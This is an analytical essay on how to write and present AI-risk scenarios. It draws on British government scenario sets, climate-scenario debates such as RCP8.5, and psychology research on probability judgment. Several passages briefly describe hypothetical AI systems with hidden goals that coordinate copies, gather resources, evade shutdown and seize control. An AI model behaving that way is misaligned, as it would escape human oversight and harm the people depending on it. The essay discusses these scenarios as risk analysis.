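The sets differ on how people might lose control. In the 2026 British scenario "Take-Off", the leading AI system has hidden goals it acquired by accident in training, and it already controls critical systems by 2030, when the scenario ends. In an outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science adds that such systems could, in the most extreme case, pose an existential threat, and it warns in its key findings that AI could cause existential harm if governments don't intervene. People also lose control of some systems in "Open Frontier", where progress slows. These rogue systems coordinate many copies of themselves, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

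The Centre for Future Generations left out one combination that could have produced a similar story, in which AI doesn't speed up its own development and nobody has a method for keeping highly capable systems to their developers' goals. The team reasoned that such a method would be less critical if systems were weaker. A reader who sees only one of the sets won't discover this real disagreement about the risk.

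The Foresight scenarios run to 2035 and have a different purpose. In one, developers build powerful AI tools with little ability to act alone. In the other, decentralised groups use technology to strengthen society's defences. The Foresight Institute chose these directions because people often mention them but rarely describe them in practical detail. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about milestones in each story, which give readers public early signs to watch. However, a society could take both directions at once, so comparing the stories won't show what depends on choosing one over the other.

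### A set for planners and a set for the public

An official who reads the British scenarios has a policy to test. The Government Office for Science suggests asking whether a plan still works in each story and where it fails. A plan that works in all five is a good one whichever story is likeliest. Someone deciding whether to worry about AI has no such plan, and mostly wants to know how likely the bad stories are. (Whether writers should try to answer that is a separate dispute.)

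Both British sets also leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies. The Government Office for Science calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also left out any mostly favourable story in 2023, because most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to control the risks and secure the benefits. These are sensible choices for a planning exercise, but members of the public who don't know about them will see a gloomier range of futures than the one the advisers thought possible. The 2026 set is more balanced, with a new scenario called "Augmented Growth" in which AI is mostly safe and the economy booms.

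Newspapers can also report one part of a set of scenarios and ignore the rest. City AM's *No10* reported the 2023 work under a headline about an "existential threat" to humanity, while Big Issue opened its report with unemployment and poverty.

A writer who borrows the method to warn the public should therefore explain how they chose the stories and what the stories leave out. If three out of four stories end in disaster, that proportion reflects the writer's choices and isn't evidence of how likely disaster is. A set can still persuade honestly by showing that different causes lead to the same outcome. For example, a reader may think it silly to worry about machines with secret goals, but that objection doesn't apply to *The Handover*, whose machines have no secret goals.

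### How a set can mislead

All the stories may depend on an assumption that nobody has noticed. Shell's first four global scenarios all had oil-producing governments raising their tax take at a renegotiation in 1975. The oil crisis came in 1973. Managers could not have learned from comparing the four stories that the date was in doubt, because it was the same in each. To find such assumptions, a writer can list every statement that is true in all the stories. Any statement that isn't a settled fact should be changed in at least one story.

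The Government Office for Science scores its 2026 scenarios on six variables from 1 (low) to 5 (high), which makes this check easy. The table shows three of the variables.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 |

In every story where AI is at least moderately capable, people adopt it widely. The government's advisers admit that they generally assumed this and that laws, costs or distrust could prevent it. "Take-Off" is the only story with the highest capability score, and it has the lowest security score. Because the set has no story in which extremely capable AI is safe, a reader might wrongly conclude that such AI must be unsafe. The 2023 set came closer to including one, with a story that scored 5 for capability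 and 4 for safety.

Users can also add a shared assumption. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high AI capability and kept only the last three scenarios in the table. That may suit its question of how the health system should use advanced AI, but this choice also removed "Open Frontier", in which fairly limited AI systems escape human control.

Outside review is a good way to find outcomes that a team has overlooked. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Its reviewers suggested that the rival powers might act more cautiously and remain divided for a long time, and the team wrote an ending for each possibility.

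A set can also look complete when it isn't. Every possible future fits somewhere in the grid for the parliamentary committee, because tests either reveal hidden goals or miss them, and one developer is either far ahead or not (if "level" covers every smaller lead). But the stories cover far fewer futures than the cells do. Suppose each cell has a 25% chance and each story adds six details, each 80% likely given the ones before it. Each story then has about a 6.6% chance, and all four together about 26%. The other 74% is the residual category, made up of futures that fit the same four cells but unfold differently.

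The Government Office for Science warns that the real future will include elements from each of its scenarios. That is good advice, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the future may also include things that are in none of them. Readers who ask which of the stories will come true have mistaken the set for a complete one. Publishing a list of rejected stories, with the reasons, helps to prevent this. For example, the Centre for Future Generations says it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought those futures unlikely.

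Other sets have stories that differ in mood but have the same causes. Wack complained that most companies' scenarios only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel. The AI equivalent is one story in which AI turns out well and another in which it turns out badly, with nothing to explain the difference. A writer can test for this by covering the endings and looking for an earlier event that separates the stories. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" pass, because AI progress slows in both but for different reasons. In "Slow Burn" the main causes are technical limits and shortages of computing power and data. In "Open Frontier" geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power.

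Scenarios can also differ in too many ways. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same capability score, but the first has modest job losses and the second has mass unemployment. They differ on all five other variables, so a reader can't tell from the scores which differences protect people's jobs.

### How many stories to write, and what to call them

Building three scenarios is tempting but risky. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack, reports his warning that when three scenarios lie along one dimension, managers tend to pick the middle one, then treat it as the forecast and the other two as its margins of error. A writer can tell that this has happened when readers start calling one scenario "central".

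Readers could make this mistake with the 2026 British set, even though it has five stories. It groups them by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and defines all three relative to current trends. Many readers will probably take "continues" as the expected course, although the government's advisers give no likelihoods. Stories that differ in two or more ways, like those for the parliamentary committee, have no obvious middle.

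Large sets are hard to use. In a second article, Wack recalls a well-known futurist presenting six scenarios. Wack thought they were beautifully written but "impenetrable", because the managers in the audience wouldn't know what to do with them. The Centre for Future Generations limited itself to about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming its readers. It also paired its endings so readers can start with five situations and compare the two endings of each.

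Wack thought that one story should always be free of surprises, even though such a future rarely comes about. Managers who don't recognise their own expectations in any of the stories are likely to feel threatened and reject the whole exercise. This seems especially relevant to warnings about AI. A sceptic who expects AI to become another ordinary technology should find a version of that future in the set that they would accept as fair. *Caught in Testing* doesn't fill that role, because even there a system develops dangerous goals. The committee's set would be better with a fifth story in which AI improves slowly and nobody comes close to losing control.

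All these rules about how many scenarios to use come from practitioners' experience. None of the planners cited here reports an experiment comparing sets of three, four and six.

The Centre for Future Generations revised its scenario names several times, choosing descriptive, memorable ones so that readers could tell the scenarios apart. A name can also influence how readers judge a scenario before they read it. The UK Government Office for Science renamed its scenario "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" in 2026, partly because it now thought AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the greatest advances took longer. It also renamed "AI 'Wild West'" to "Open Frontier", and the new version gives more attention to the benefits of widely available AI.

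The most useful names describe what causes the outcome. "Loss of Control" works as the name of a single ending in the Brussels set, but would be confusing in the committee's set, where two stories end that way. The names *The Handover* and *The Trusted System* describe how control is lost in each.

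## Deciding whether to give the scenarios probabilities

Members of the public who read the parliamentary committee's four stories will want to know how likely each one is, and will make their own guesses if the writer gives no figures. But a realistic probability for one detailed story is very small, which gives sceptical readers a reason to dismiss it, and percentages make stories meant as illustrations look like forecasts. None of the AI scenario sets described above gives its stories probabilities.

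Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether to give scenarios probabilities. They have also seen how readers treat a scenario when nobody has clearly told them how likely it is.

### The argument over the emissions scenarios of 2000

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Modellers had produced them using six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and the IPCC attached no likelihoods to them. In the same report, the IPCC warned that some uncertainty comes from what modellers leave out for lack of knowledge, and that nobody can quantify or remove this uncertainty, even in principle.

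The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed with the decision, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. In a later summary of the dispute, the IPCC (2007) gave his side's reasoning that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision makers inevitably will, without the techniques experts use to control known biases in judgment. For example, a city that builds its sea wall for a one-metre rise rather than two has acted on an estimate of some kind, even if nobody wrote it down.

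Two months later Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one (*Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, 2001). The IPCC summarizes their side as an argument from "deep uncertainty". Experts disagree about which models to use, what numbers to put into them and how the parts interact, so a probability obtained by asking them may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

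The history of the highest emissions pathway largely supports Schneider's claim about what readers will do. The other side is right that the numbers rest on judgment. Two decades later, *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, which set out to supply such figures, still reported no consensus on the probability distribution of future emissions. But this objection applies more strongly to the IPCC than to most writers on AI. An intergovernmental panel that publishes a probability seems to speak for a whole field. Five people who write a scenario can say the figure is their own, and readers can weigh it accordingly.

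M. Granger Morgan and David Keith raised a more basic objection to storylines in their 2008 paper *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide*. They argued that a few detailed storylines without probabilities tend to make people overconfident. Each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways the world could reach the same result. A planner who has read four vivid stories may therefore expect a narrower range of futures than before, although the stories were meant to widen it.

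Morgan and Keith proposed probabilistic projections designed for particular decisions. For an electricity company choosing between power stations, this might mean a probability distribution for the price of carbon in 2040, without a storyline. The proposal suits emissions well because they are measured in tonnes, and a forecaster can assign probabilities to different amounts. It suits AI less well because some outcomes, such as loss of control, are not quantities. Researchers can put a probability distribution on the year in which AI systems first do some task, but to estimate the probability of loss of control, they first have to divide possible futures into categories.

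### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate modellers published four new emissions pathways, each named after the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that human activity would cause by 2100. The highest, RCP8.5 (RCP stands for representative concentration pathway), described a world without climate policy in which carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by the end of the century. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it was at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time, and that it was never a likely outcome, even in a world that did nothing about climate change.

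Many of the scientists who used it thought otherwise. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that a sizeable share of recent research on climate impacts relied on RCP8.5, and that people often called it "business as usual". For example, *Projecting potential distribution of Eucryptorrhynchus scrobiculatus Motschulsky and E. brandti (Harold)* estimates where two species of weevil could live in a warmer climate, and calls RCP8.5 the business-as-usual scenario "and perhaps the most likely".

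*Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korea, treats RCP8.5 as what will happen if current emissions continue. To show what policy could achieve, it compares the damage under RCP8.5 with the damage under RCP4.5, a pathway with much lower emissions. If the world was never likely to follow RCP8.5, this comparison credits policy with preventing damage that probably would not have happened anyway.

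Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The name "business as usual" also did some harm, because it suggests a single future in which nobody acts. Several no-policy scenarios fitted that description, and the lowest had emissions similar to those in RCP4.5.

The 90th percentile could also be misread as meaning that a scenario at that level has a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this is wrong because the modellers had not designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely, so counting them doesn't measure a probability. If one team had published twenty more scenarios with heavy coal use, RCP8.5 would have dropped to a lower percentile even though its likelihood hadn't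 changed.

In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and said more realistic baselines would make for better policy. The replies were mixed. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) pointed out that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather with a similar message. In *BAU wow wow*, Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think the change would be very substantive. Some researchers also argued that total emissions up to then still matched RCP8.5.

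Later events showed that Mann's worry was reasonable. In April 2026 the scientists who design these scenarios announced that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor had become implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions. In May Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, replied that the IPCC hadn't developed the scenario and that scenarios of this kind aren't predictions. They quote Detlef van Vuuren, a longtime developer of such scenarios, as saying that RCP8.5 was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario and it was always meant like that". Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, interpreted the lower emissions in the new set as a continuing retreat.

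Some scientists mistook a worst case published without a probability for the most likely future, and a president later treated its retirement as a failed prediction. A published probability would likely have prevented some of this confusion. Someone who saw "about 5%" (an invented figure) beside the scenario's name could hardly have called it "perhaps the most likely", and in 2026 Van Vuuren could have pointed to the figure instead of explaining what the modellers had meant. But an estimate made in 2011 might not have been so low. Global emissions had risen by 30% in the previous ten years and coal use by nearly 50%, so a panel of experts might well have said 20% or 30%, and critics would now be quoting that figure.

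### What the newest climate scenarios do

The replacement set has seven scenarios, named for their emissions, from "High" to "Low-to-Negative". In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) still give them no probabilities. They say that probabilistic projections can be valuable but depend on subjective judgments that researchers in the field don't widely share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood", and they accept that the real future may fall outside the range.

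They do, however, indicate relative likelihood. The High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible" and the Very Low scenario keeps warming as low as plausible, so they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that they also warn against treating the Medium scenario, which extends the policies of 2025, as the most likely one. The warning is necessary because the name makes it easy to repeat the mistake Wack described, in which managers adopt the middle scenario as their forecast. People who see only a chart with a line marked "Medium" may never come across the warning.

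Climate researchers are much more willing to give probabilities for what follows from a scenario. Hausfather ran the emissions in the Medium scenario through 841 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with past warming. The middle estimate for 2100 was 2.9°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a 5–95% range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C. For the High scenario, the middle estimate was 3.3°C, with a range of 2.6°C to 4.4°C. Removing the most extreme emissions from the set of scenarios therefore didn't remove the possibility of extreme warming. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* makes the same point.

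These are conditional probabilities. They concern how the climate would respond to a given amount of emissions, and leave open how much people will emit. A writer on AI can likewise estimate how likely people are to lose control if, say, most hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI systems. This is particularly useful when readers can influence the condition. A minister deciding whether to allow that dependence needs to know the risks of each choice more than the odds of each being made. The writer shouldn't imply that the estimate is as well supported as Hausfather's, which draws on 841 models, because nobody has a comparable set of models of human dependence on AI.

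### *The Limits to Growth* and its standard run

A disclaimer may not prevent people from remembering a set of scenarios as a single prediction. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presents about a dozen runs of a computer model that simulated the world's population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how the world worked, growth ended in collapse before 2100. Growth also ended in collapse in runs with larger resources or better technology. In other runs, people deliberately limited growth and the world reached a stable state.

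The book warned readers that its graphs showed general tendencies, not exact predictions for particular years. Its opponents nevertheless claimed for decades that it had predicted the world would run out of oil by 1992. The claim comes from a table of natural resources, not from any run of the model. The table says oil would last 20 years if consumption keeps growing and there are no reserves beyond those already known, and 50 years if reserves are five times larger. People who quoted only the 20-year figure treated one of two conditional estimates as a forecast.

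The book's first conclusion was a conditional forecast that the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years if existing growth trends continued unchanged. Critics can fairly hold the book to that forecast, but not to a date on which the oil runs out. The name "standard run" probably also encouraged readers to treat that scenario as a prediction, because "standard" sounds like "expected", much as "business as usual" does.

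### Plausibility and probability

Many scenario planners think a scenario needs to be plausible but doesn't need a probability. Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and its planners thought the distant future too open for such a list. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", meaning that it could happen. On this view, a planner checks whether each step could follow from the one before without estimating how often it would.

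Plausibility and probability are hard to keep apart. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, hoped to dissolve some of the field's "infertile distinctions", though they called their findings tentative. Van Vuuren and colleagues define plausibility as a likelihood that isn't negligible, which makes it a probability above some unstated minimum. A planner who rejects a story because "that would never happen" is also making a rough judgment of probability.

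The distinction still helps a planning team choose which stories to develop. A plan may have to work in a future that has only a 3% chance of happening, and arguing over whether the chance is 2% or 4% would waste the team's time.

Calling a scenario "plausible" is much less useful to a lay reader. Suppose a newspaper prints two stories and calls both plausible. One belongs to a kind of future with a 20% chance and the other to a kind with a 1% chance (both figures invented). The word is equally true of both, so it can't help readers decide which should concern them more. In everyday English "plausible" is also close to "likely", so some readers will take it as the forecast the planner was trying to avoid.

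Worse, adding detail can make a story more plausible in the everyday sense while making it less probable, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman added an invasion to their forecast. Some planners see good storytelling as a way to make a future plausible to decision makers, and it may work very well for getting executives to take an unfamiliar idea seriously. But it will mislead readers who judge a warning about AI by how coherent the story is. Telling them only that a story is plausible therefore gives them almost no protection against the conjunction problem.

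### A worked example: three scenarios and everything else

Suppose a writer wants to assign probabilities to three scenarios about AI. Each scenario stands for a class of futures that share an important feature, and the writer defines the classes before estimating their probabilities. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- *Seizure*: by 2050 AI systems have permanently taken control against the wishes of the people running them (10%).
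- *Handover*: by 2050 people have given AI systems so much authority that they can never take it back (15%).
- *Recovery*: AI systems cause a disaster that kills at least a thousand people, but people are still in control in 2050 (20%).

The classes must not overlap, but some futures could fit two of them. For instance, people might hand over the power stations, and the systems might then seize everything else. The writer needs a rule for such cases, perhaps that any future with open defiance counts as *Seizure*.

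The three classes have a total probability of 45%, which leaves 55% for a residual category. This category includes futures in which AI develops slowly and safely, futures in which a treaty stops it, and futures that nobody has imagined.

Leaving out the residual category can badly mislead readers. People who see only 10%, 15% and 20% may assume that one of the three must happen and scale the figures up to total 100%, which gives about 22%, 33% and 44%. They would then put the chance of losing control at 56%, although the writer gave the two classes in which it happens a combined probability of only 25%.

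The writer gets the 55% by subtracting the other three figures from 100%, so anyone who accepts those figures has accepted this one too. That answers an objection one might draw from the IPCC's warning about omissions, that the 55% looks like false precision if nobody can quantify what they have failed to think of. A critic who thinks the writer has underestimated the unknown must think 45% is too much for the known classes. That is a fair criticism, and the writer can respond by lowering those three figures.

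The residual category also contains some futures in which people lose control by another route. The writer can't calculate their share by subtraction and has to guess it. If they make up between 5 and 20 of the 55 percentage points, the chance of losing control by any route is between 30% and 45%. The width of this range shows readers how much of the estimate depends on routes the writer can't describe.

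### Why the number belongs to the class and not the story

If each story adds six details at 80% each, as in the committee's set, it has about 26% of the probability of its class.

| | The class of futures | The story as told |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 10% | 3% |
| Handover | 15% | 4% |
| Recovery | 20% | 5% |
| Everything else | 55% | 88% |

The figures in the last column are correct, but they give the probability of each story with all its details, which hardly anyone needs to know. A hospital manager deciding whether to keep paper records cares about any gradual handover, not just one that involves exactly eight companies and eleven days of blackouts. A reader who sees 4% beside the handover story will probably think the danger itself has a 4% chance, when the writer's estimate is about four times that.

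A story's probability also depends on how much detail the writer includes. If the recovery story had twelve such details instead of six, its probability would fall from 5% to about 1.4%. It would then seem less likely than the seizure story, although its class is twice as likely, and readers comparing the stories would rank the dangers in the wrong order.

Events can also refute a story quickly. Suppose the seizure story has an AI system escape from Norvane in 2031, and the year passes without an escape. The story's probability is now zero, but the class has lost only the futures in which a seizure would have begun by then, so the writer might lower the class's probability from 10% to 9%. A writer who had published a probability only for the story would have nothing left to revise, and critics could say that the prediction had failed.

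Van Vuuren and colleagues make a similar separation without using numbers. Many different histories of population, technology and politics could produce the same emissions, so they call their storylines illustrative and name the scenarios after the emissions. Researchers can then combine an emissions pathway with a different account of how society develops. Writers on AI can likewise use the name of the class as the title and treat the story as one example.

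### What to print

A team testing its own plans can usually leave out probabilities, as long as it says which scenarios it considers extreme and warns against treating the middle one as a forecast. Writers who have no view on the probabilities should also leave them out, because making up numbers is worse than admitting they don't know. But a writer trying to persuade the public that a danger is serious already has some view of how likely it is. If the writer doesn't state that view, readers have to infer a probability from how many scenarios end badly or how well they are written.

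The probability of the outcome should come first, because most readers want to know it, followed by the probabilities of the classes of scenarios. A range is better than a single figure if the writer's estimate changes from week to week. Co-writers who disagree can print each person's estimate. Dates need the same care, since a single year without an explanation is easy to misread. For example, readers of *AI 2027* mistook the most likely year behind the scenario for the median.

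For the invented set, the note might read:

> We think there is a 30–45% chance that humans will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2050. About 10 percentage points of this come from futures in which AI systems seize control, and about 15 from futures in which people hand it over. The rest is our guess about routes we have not described. We have not measured any of these figures, and other informed people would give different ones. Our first two stories show one way each kind of loss could happen. Each story is much less likely than the kind of future it illustrates, because its names, dates and incidents could all be different.

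## How several scenarios change readers' probability estimates

Readers of that note learn that its writers put the chance of losing control at 30–45%. But they have also read the stories, and both stories and lists of causes change how likely an outcome seems, even to people who have the correct figure in front of them. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with elections, sports and illnesses. Two of their findings seem to conflict when applied to a set of scenarios. A second story can weaken readers' belief in the first, while the two together raise their estimate of the outcome's probability.

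### Imagining one future

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained an event, and attributed it to the causal links that an explanation creates. Carroll argued that making the event easier to imagine may be enough to produce the effect.

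*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes one of those earlier experiments. In 1977 Ross and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Although everyone knew the event was hypothetical, people who had explained it thought it more likely. Similarly, in the experiments on fiction labels, readers let a story influence them even though they knew it was invented. The effect can also last. In a later study by Anderson, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

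In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such studies, Koehler argues that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true, then judge how well it fits the evidence and neglect the alternatives. On his account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

Following the plot of a scenario seems to be such a task. But participants in these experiments usually had to produce the explanation or mental picture themselves, which takes more effort than reading. In their summary of the research, Tešić and Hahn write that providing an explanation for an event consistently increases confidence in it. The effect therefore probably extends to readers, but nobody can estimate how large it is for a long AI scenario from a student's paragraph about an election.

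### Listing routes to the same outcome

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler propose that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, so they can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident". But people generally judge the longer description more probable, because the list reminds them of deaths they might have overlooked and makes each kind more noticeable. According to *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), researchers have since found this "unpacking effect" in estimates of patients' survival, product failures and trial verdicts.

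The total also rises when people estimate the parts one at a time. In an invented example, a reader puts the chance of losing control to AI systems by 2050 at 20%. When asked about the routes separately, the reader gives 12% to a seizure of power, 11% to a gradual handover and 7% to all other routes, which adds up to 30%. If the routes don't overlap, the 20% and the 30% describe the same set of futures, so at least one is wrong.

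Tversky and Koehler express the theory as a formula. A person compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A by judging how much support each has, which means roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of H is its share of the total:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Unpacking a hypothesis tends to increase its support, so it matters which side of the question the writer unpacks. All the support values in the table are invented. H is the hypothesis that people lose control, and A is the hypothesis that they keep it.

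| What the question spells out | Support for losing control | Support for keeping it | Judged chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Routes to losing control | 28 | 80 | 26% |
| Ways of keeping control | 20 | 110 | 15% |
| Both | 28 | 110 | 20% |

The four questions are about the same event, and the reader learns nothing between them except the scenarios they list. A writer who describes five routes to disaster and sums up every good future as "or things turn out fine" is asking the second question. Cappelen and colleagues, who set out four ways for humanity to survive, come closer to asking the third. Writing out both good and bad scenarios is fairer than writing out only one kind, though the answer returned to about 20% here only because of the numbers chosen.

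Tversky and Koehler also report that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when they estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. Asking "in how many of 100 futures like this one would people lose control?" may therefore reduce the excess. In the heart attack question, people also committed the conjunction fallacy less often when they gave counts out of 100.

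The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them will add up to 100%, but this doesn't always happen. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues cite an experiment in which the totals were below 100%, and in their own experiments they found totals both above and below it. A reader who gives a 20% chance of losing control of AI may therefore give only a 70% chance of keeping it, so a writer who wants to know both estimates has to ask for both.

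### Routes that the writer leaves out

Unpacking changes how people judge the possibilities on a list. Engineers and psychologists have also asked how people treat possibilities missing from the list. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew trees for a car that fails to start, with four to eight branches such as "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems".

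In one test in *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff and colleagues, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of a fault tree. Some saw a tree with seven main branches, and others saw a version without three of them. A car that fails for one of the three missing reasons still fails, so the second group should have put all those cases under "all other problems". The paper concludes that both mechanics and students were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out.

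According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made more accurate estimates from an incomplete tree than people who knew less, but they still moved too few cases into the last category. Mechanics know from experience why cars fail, but no one has comparable experience of losing control to AI, so specialists may be little better than other readers at noticing a missing route.

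These results show why listing a residual category may not be enough. In the invented set from the previous section, *Recovery* had a 20% chance and "everything else" had 55%. If the writer had left out *Recovery*, "everything else" should have risen to 75%. Readers making their own estimates would probably move only some of those 20 points there and spread the rest over *Seizure* and *Handover*. People lose control in both of those scenarios, so leaving out a future in which people keep control would raise readers' estimate of the chance that people lose it.

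A writer can reduce this risk by naming some of the outcomes in the residual category. For example, "everything else, including slow progress, an effective treaty and a disaster that people recover from" gives readers more to consider than "everything else" alone. This advice follows from the unpacking effect, though Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects.

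### When listing the routes makes the outcome seem less likely

Giving each route its own probability can reverse the usual effect. Karmarkar and Kupor told online participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new bacterial infection from a flea bite. One group then read that a single kind of flea caused the infection, and a second group read that seven kinds did. The third group read about the same seven kinds with a probability for each, such as 8%, and these added up to 58%. All three groups rated how likely the infection was on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". The averages come from 376 people.

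| What people read after the 58% | Average position on the slider (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds, without separate probabilities | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds, each with its own probability | 47.9 |

Listing causes made the infection seem more likely, as support theory predicts, but listing them with their probabilities made it seem less likely than giving no list. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that each small probability makes people think of reasons the event might not happen, and that people then combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than adding.

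Dividing an outcome among several causes can lower readers' estimates even when none of the causes is unlikely. When 400 people read about an allergic reaction with an 86% chance, those who saw it divided into two causes, at 46% and 40%, placed it at 70.5 on the slider, compared with 77.4 for those who saw only one cause. In another comparison, some participants read that a medicine gave 70% of people a headache through one protein, while others read about the same 70% plus another 0.001% through a second protein. The second group rated a headache less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 instead of 7.5, although the stated chance was slightly higher.

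This complicates the advice to print the outcome's probability first and then those of the classes. Some readers of the example note may feel that the risk is closer to the 10% or 15% for a single route than to the total. Putting the total first doesn't seem to prevent this. In an experiment about whether turmeric affects the immune system, Karmarkar and Kupor made 454 people confirm that they had read the total of 70% before continuing. Those who then saw it broken down still rated the effect less likely than those who didn't (71.6 against 76.3). The drop appeared whether turmeric was said to harm or boost the immune system, so wishful thinking about dangers can't fully explain it.

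Leaving out the breakdown would still be a mistake, because a minister choosing between protecting laboratories and protecting hospitals needs to know which route the writer thinks is more likely. The slider recorded how likely the event felt, so someone who moved it to 48 might have answered "58%" if asked for a number. But the experiments do show that readers can know the total and still respond to its parts.

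A poor choice of examples can lower the estimate in another way. Karmarkar and Kupor cite Sloman and colleagues, who found in 2004 that listing only some examples of a category can make the whole category seem less likely. The listed examples keep people from thinking of others. The risk is greatest when the examples are atypical. A writer who illustrates loss of control with an AI that bribes a monarch and another that hijacks a space station may lead readers to overlook the ordinary ways people could come to depend on AI systems.

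### A second story can undo the effect of the first

If an imagined future seems more likely because people neglect the alternatives, making them consider an alternative should reduce the effect. Hirt and Markman tested this in May and June 1993 with 115 volunteers who knew a lot about baseball. The volunteers read about the seven teams in the National League's East division. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might come first. Others did this and then explained how a different team might win. Afterwards, everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would come first.

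| What the volunteers explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining how the Expos could win raised the estimated chance of an Expos win by 23 percentage points. Explaining how a second, plausible team could win removed nearly all of that increase. The exception was the Florida Marlins, a team in its first season that the volunteers who explained nothing ranked last by a wide margin. Explaining a Marlins win was so hard that it barely reduced confidence in the Expos.

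The second story removed the effect of the first, but the resulting estimates weren't necessarily good. People who explained nothing gave the Expos 46%, yet on average they ranked another team, the Phillies, slightly higher. If they thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, the two teams would account for at least 92%, leaving at most 8% for the other five. Hirt and Markman asked for a probability only for the Expos, so we can't check this. But it looks like the pattern support theory predicts, in which estimates for separate possibilities add up to too much.

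An earlier experiment of theirs helps explain why a second story works. They gave 307 students information about two firefighters that supported no relationship between taking risks and success in the job, and asked how the two were related. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better gave an average estimate of 0.65 for the correlation, and those who explained why risk-takers might do worse gave −0.17. Students who explained any two of the three possibilities (better, worse or no difference) gave averages between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 from those who explained nothing.

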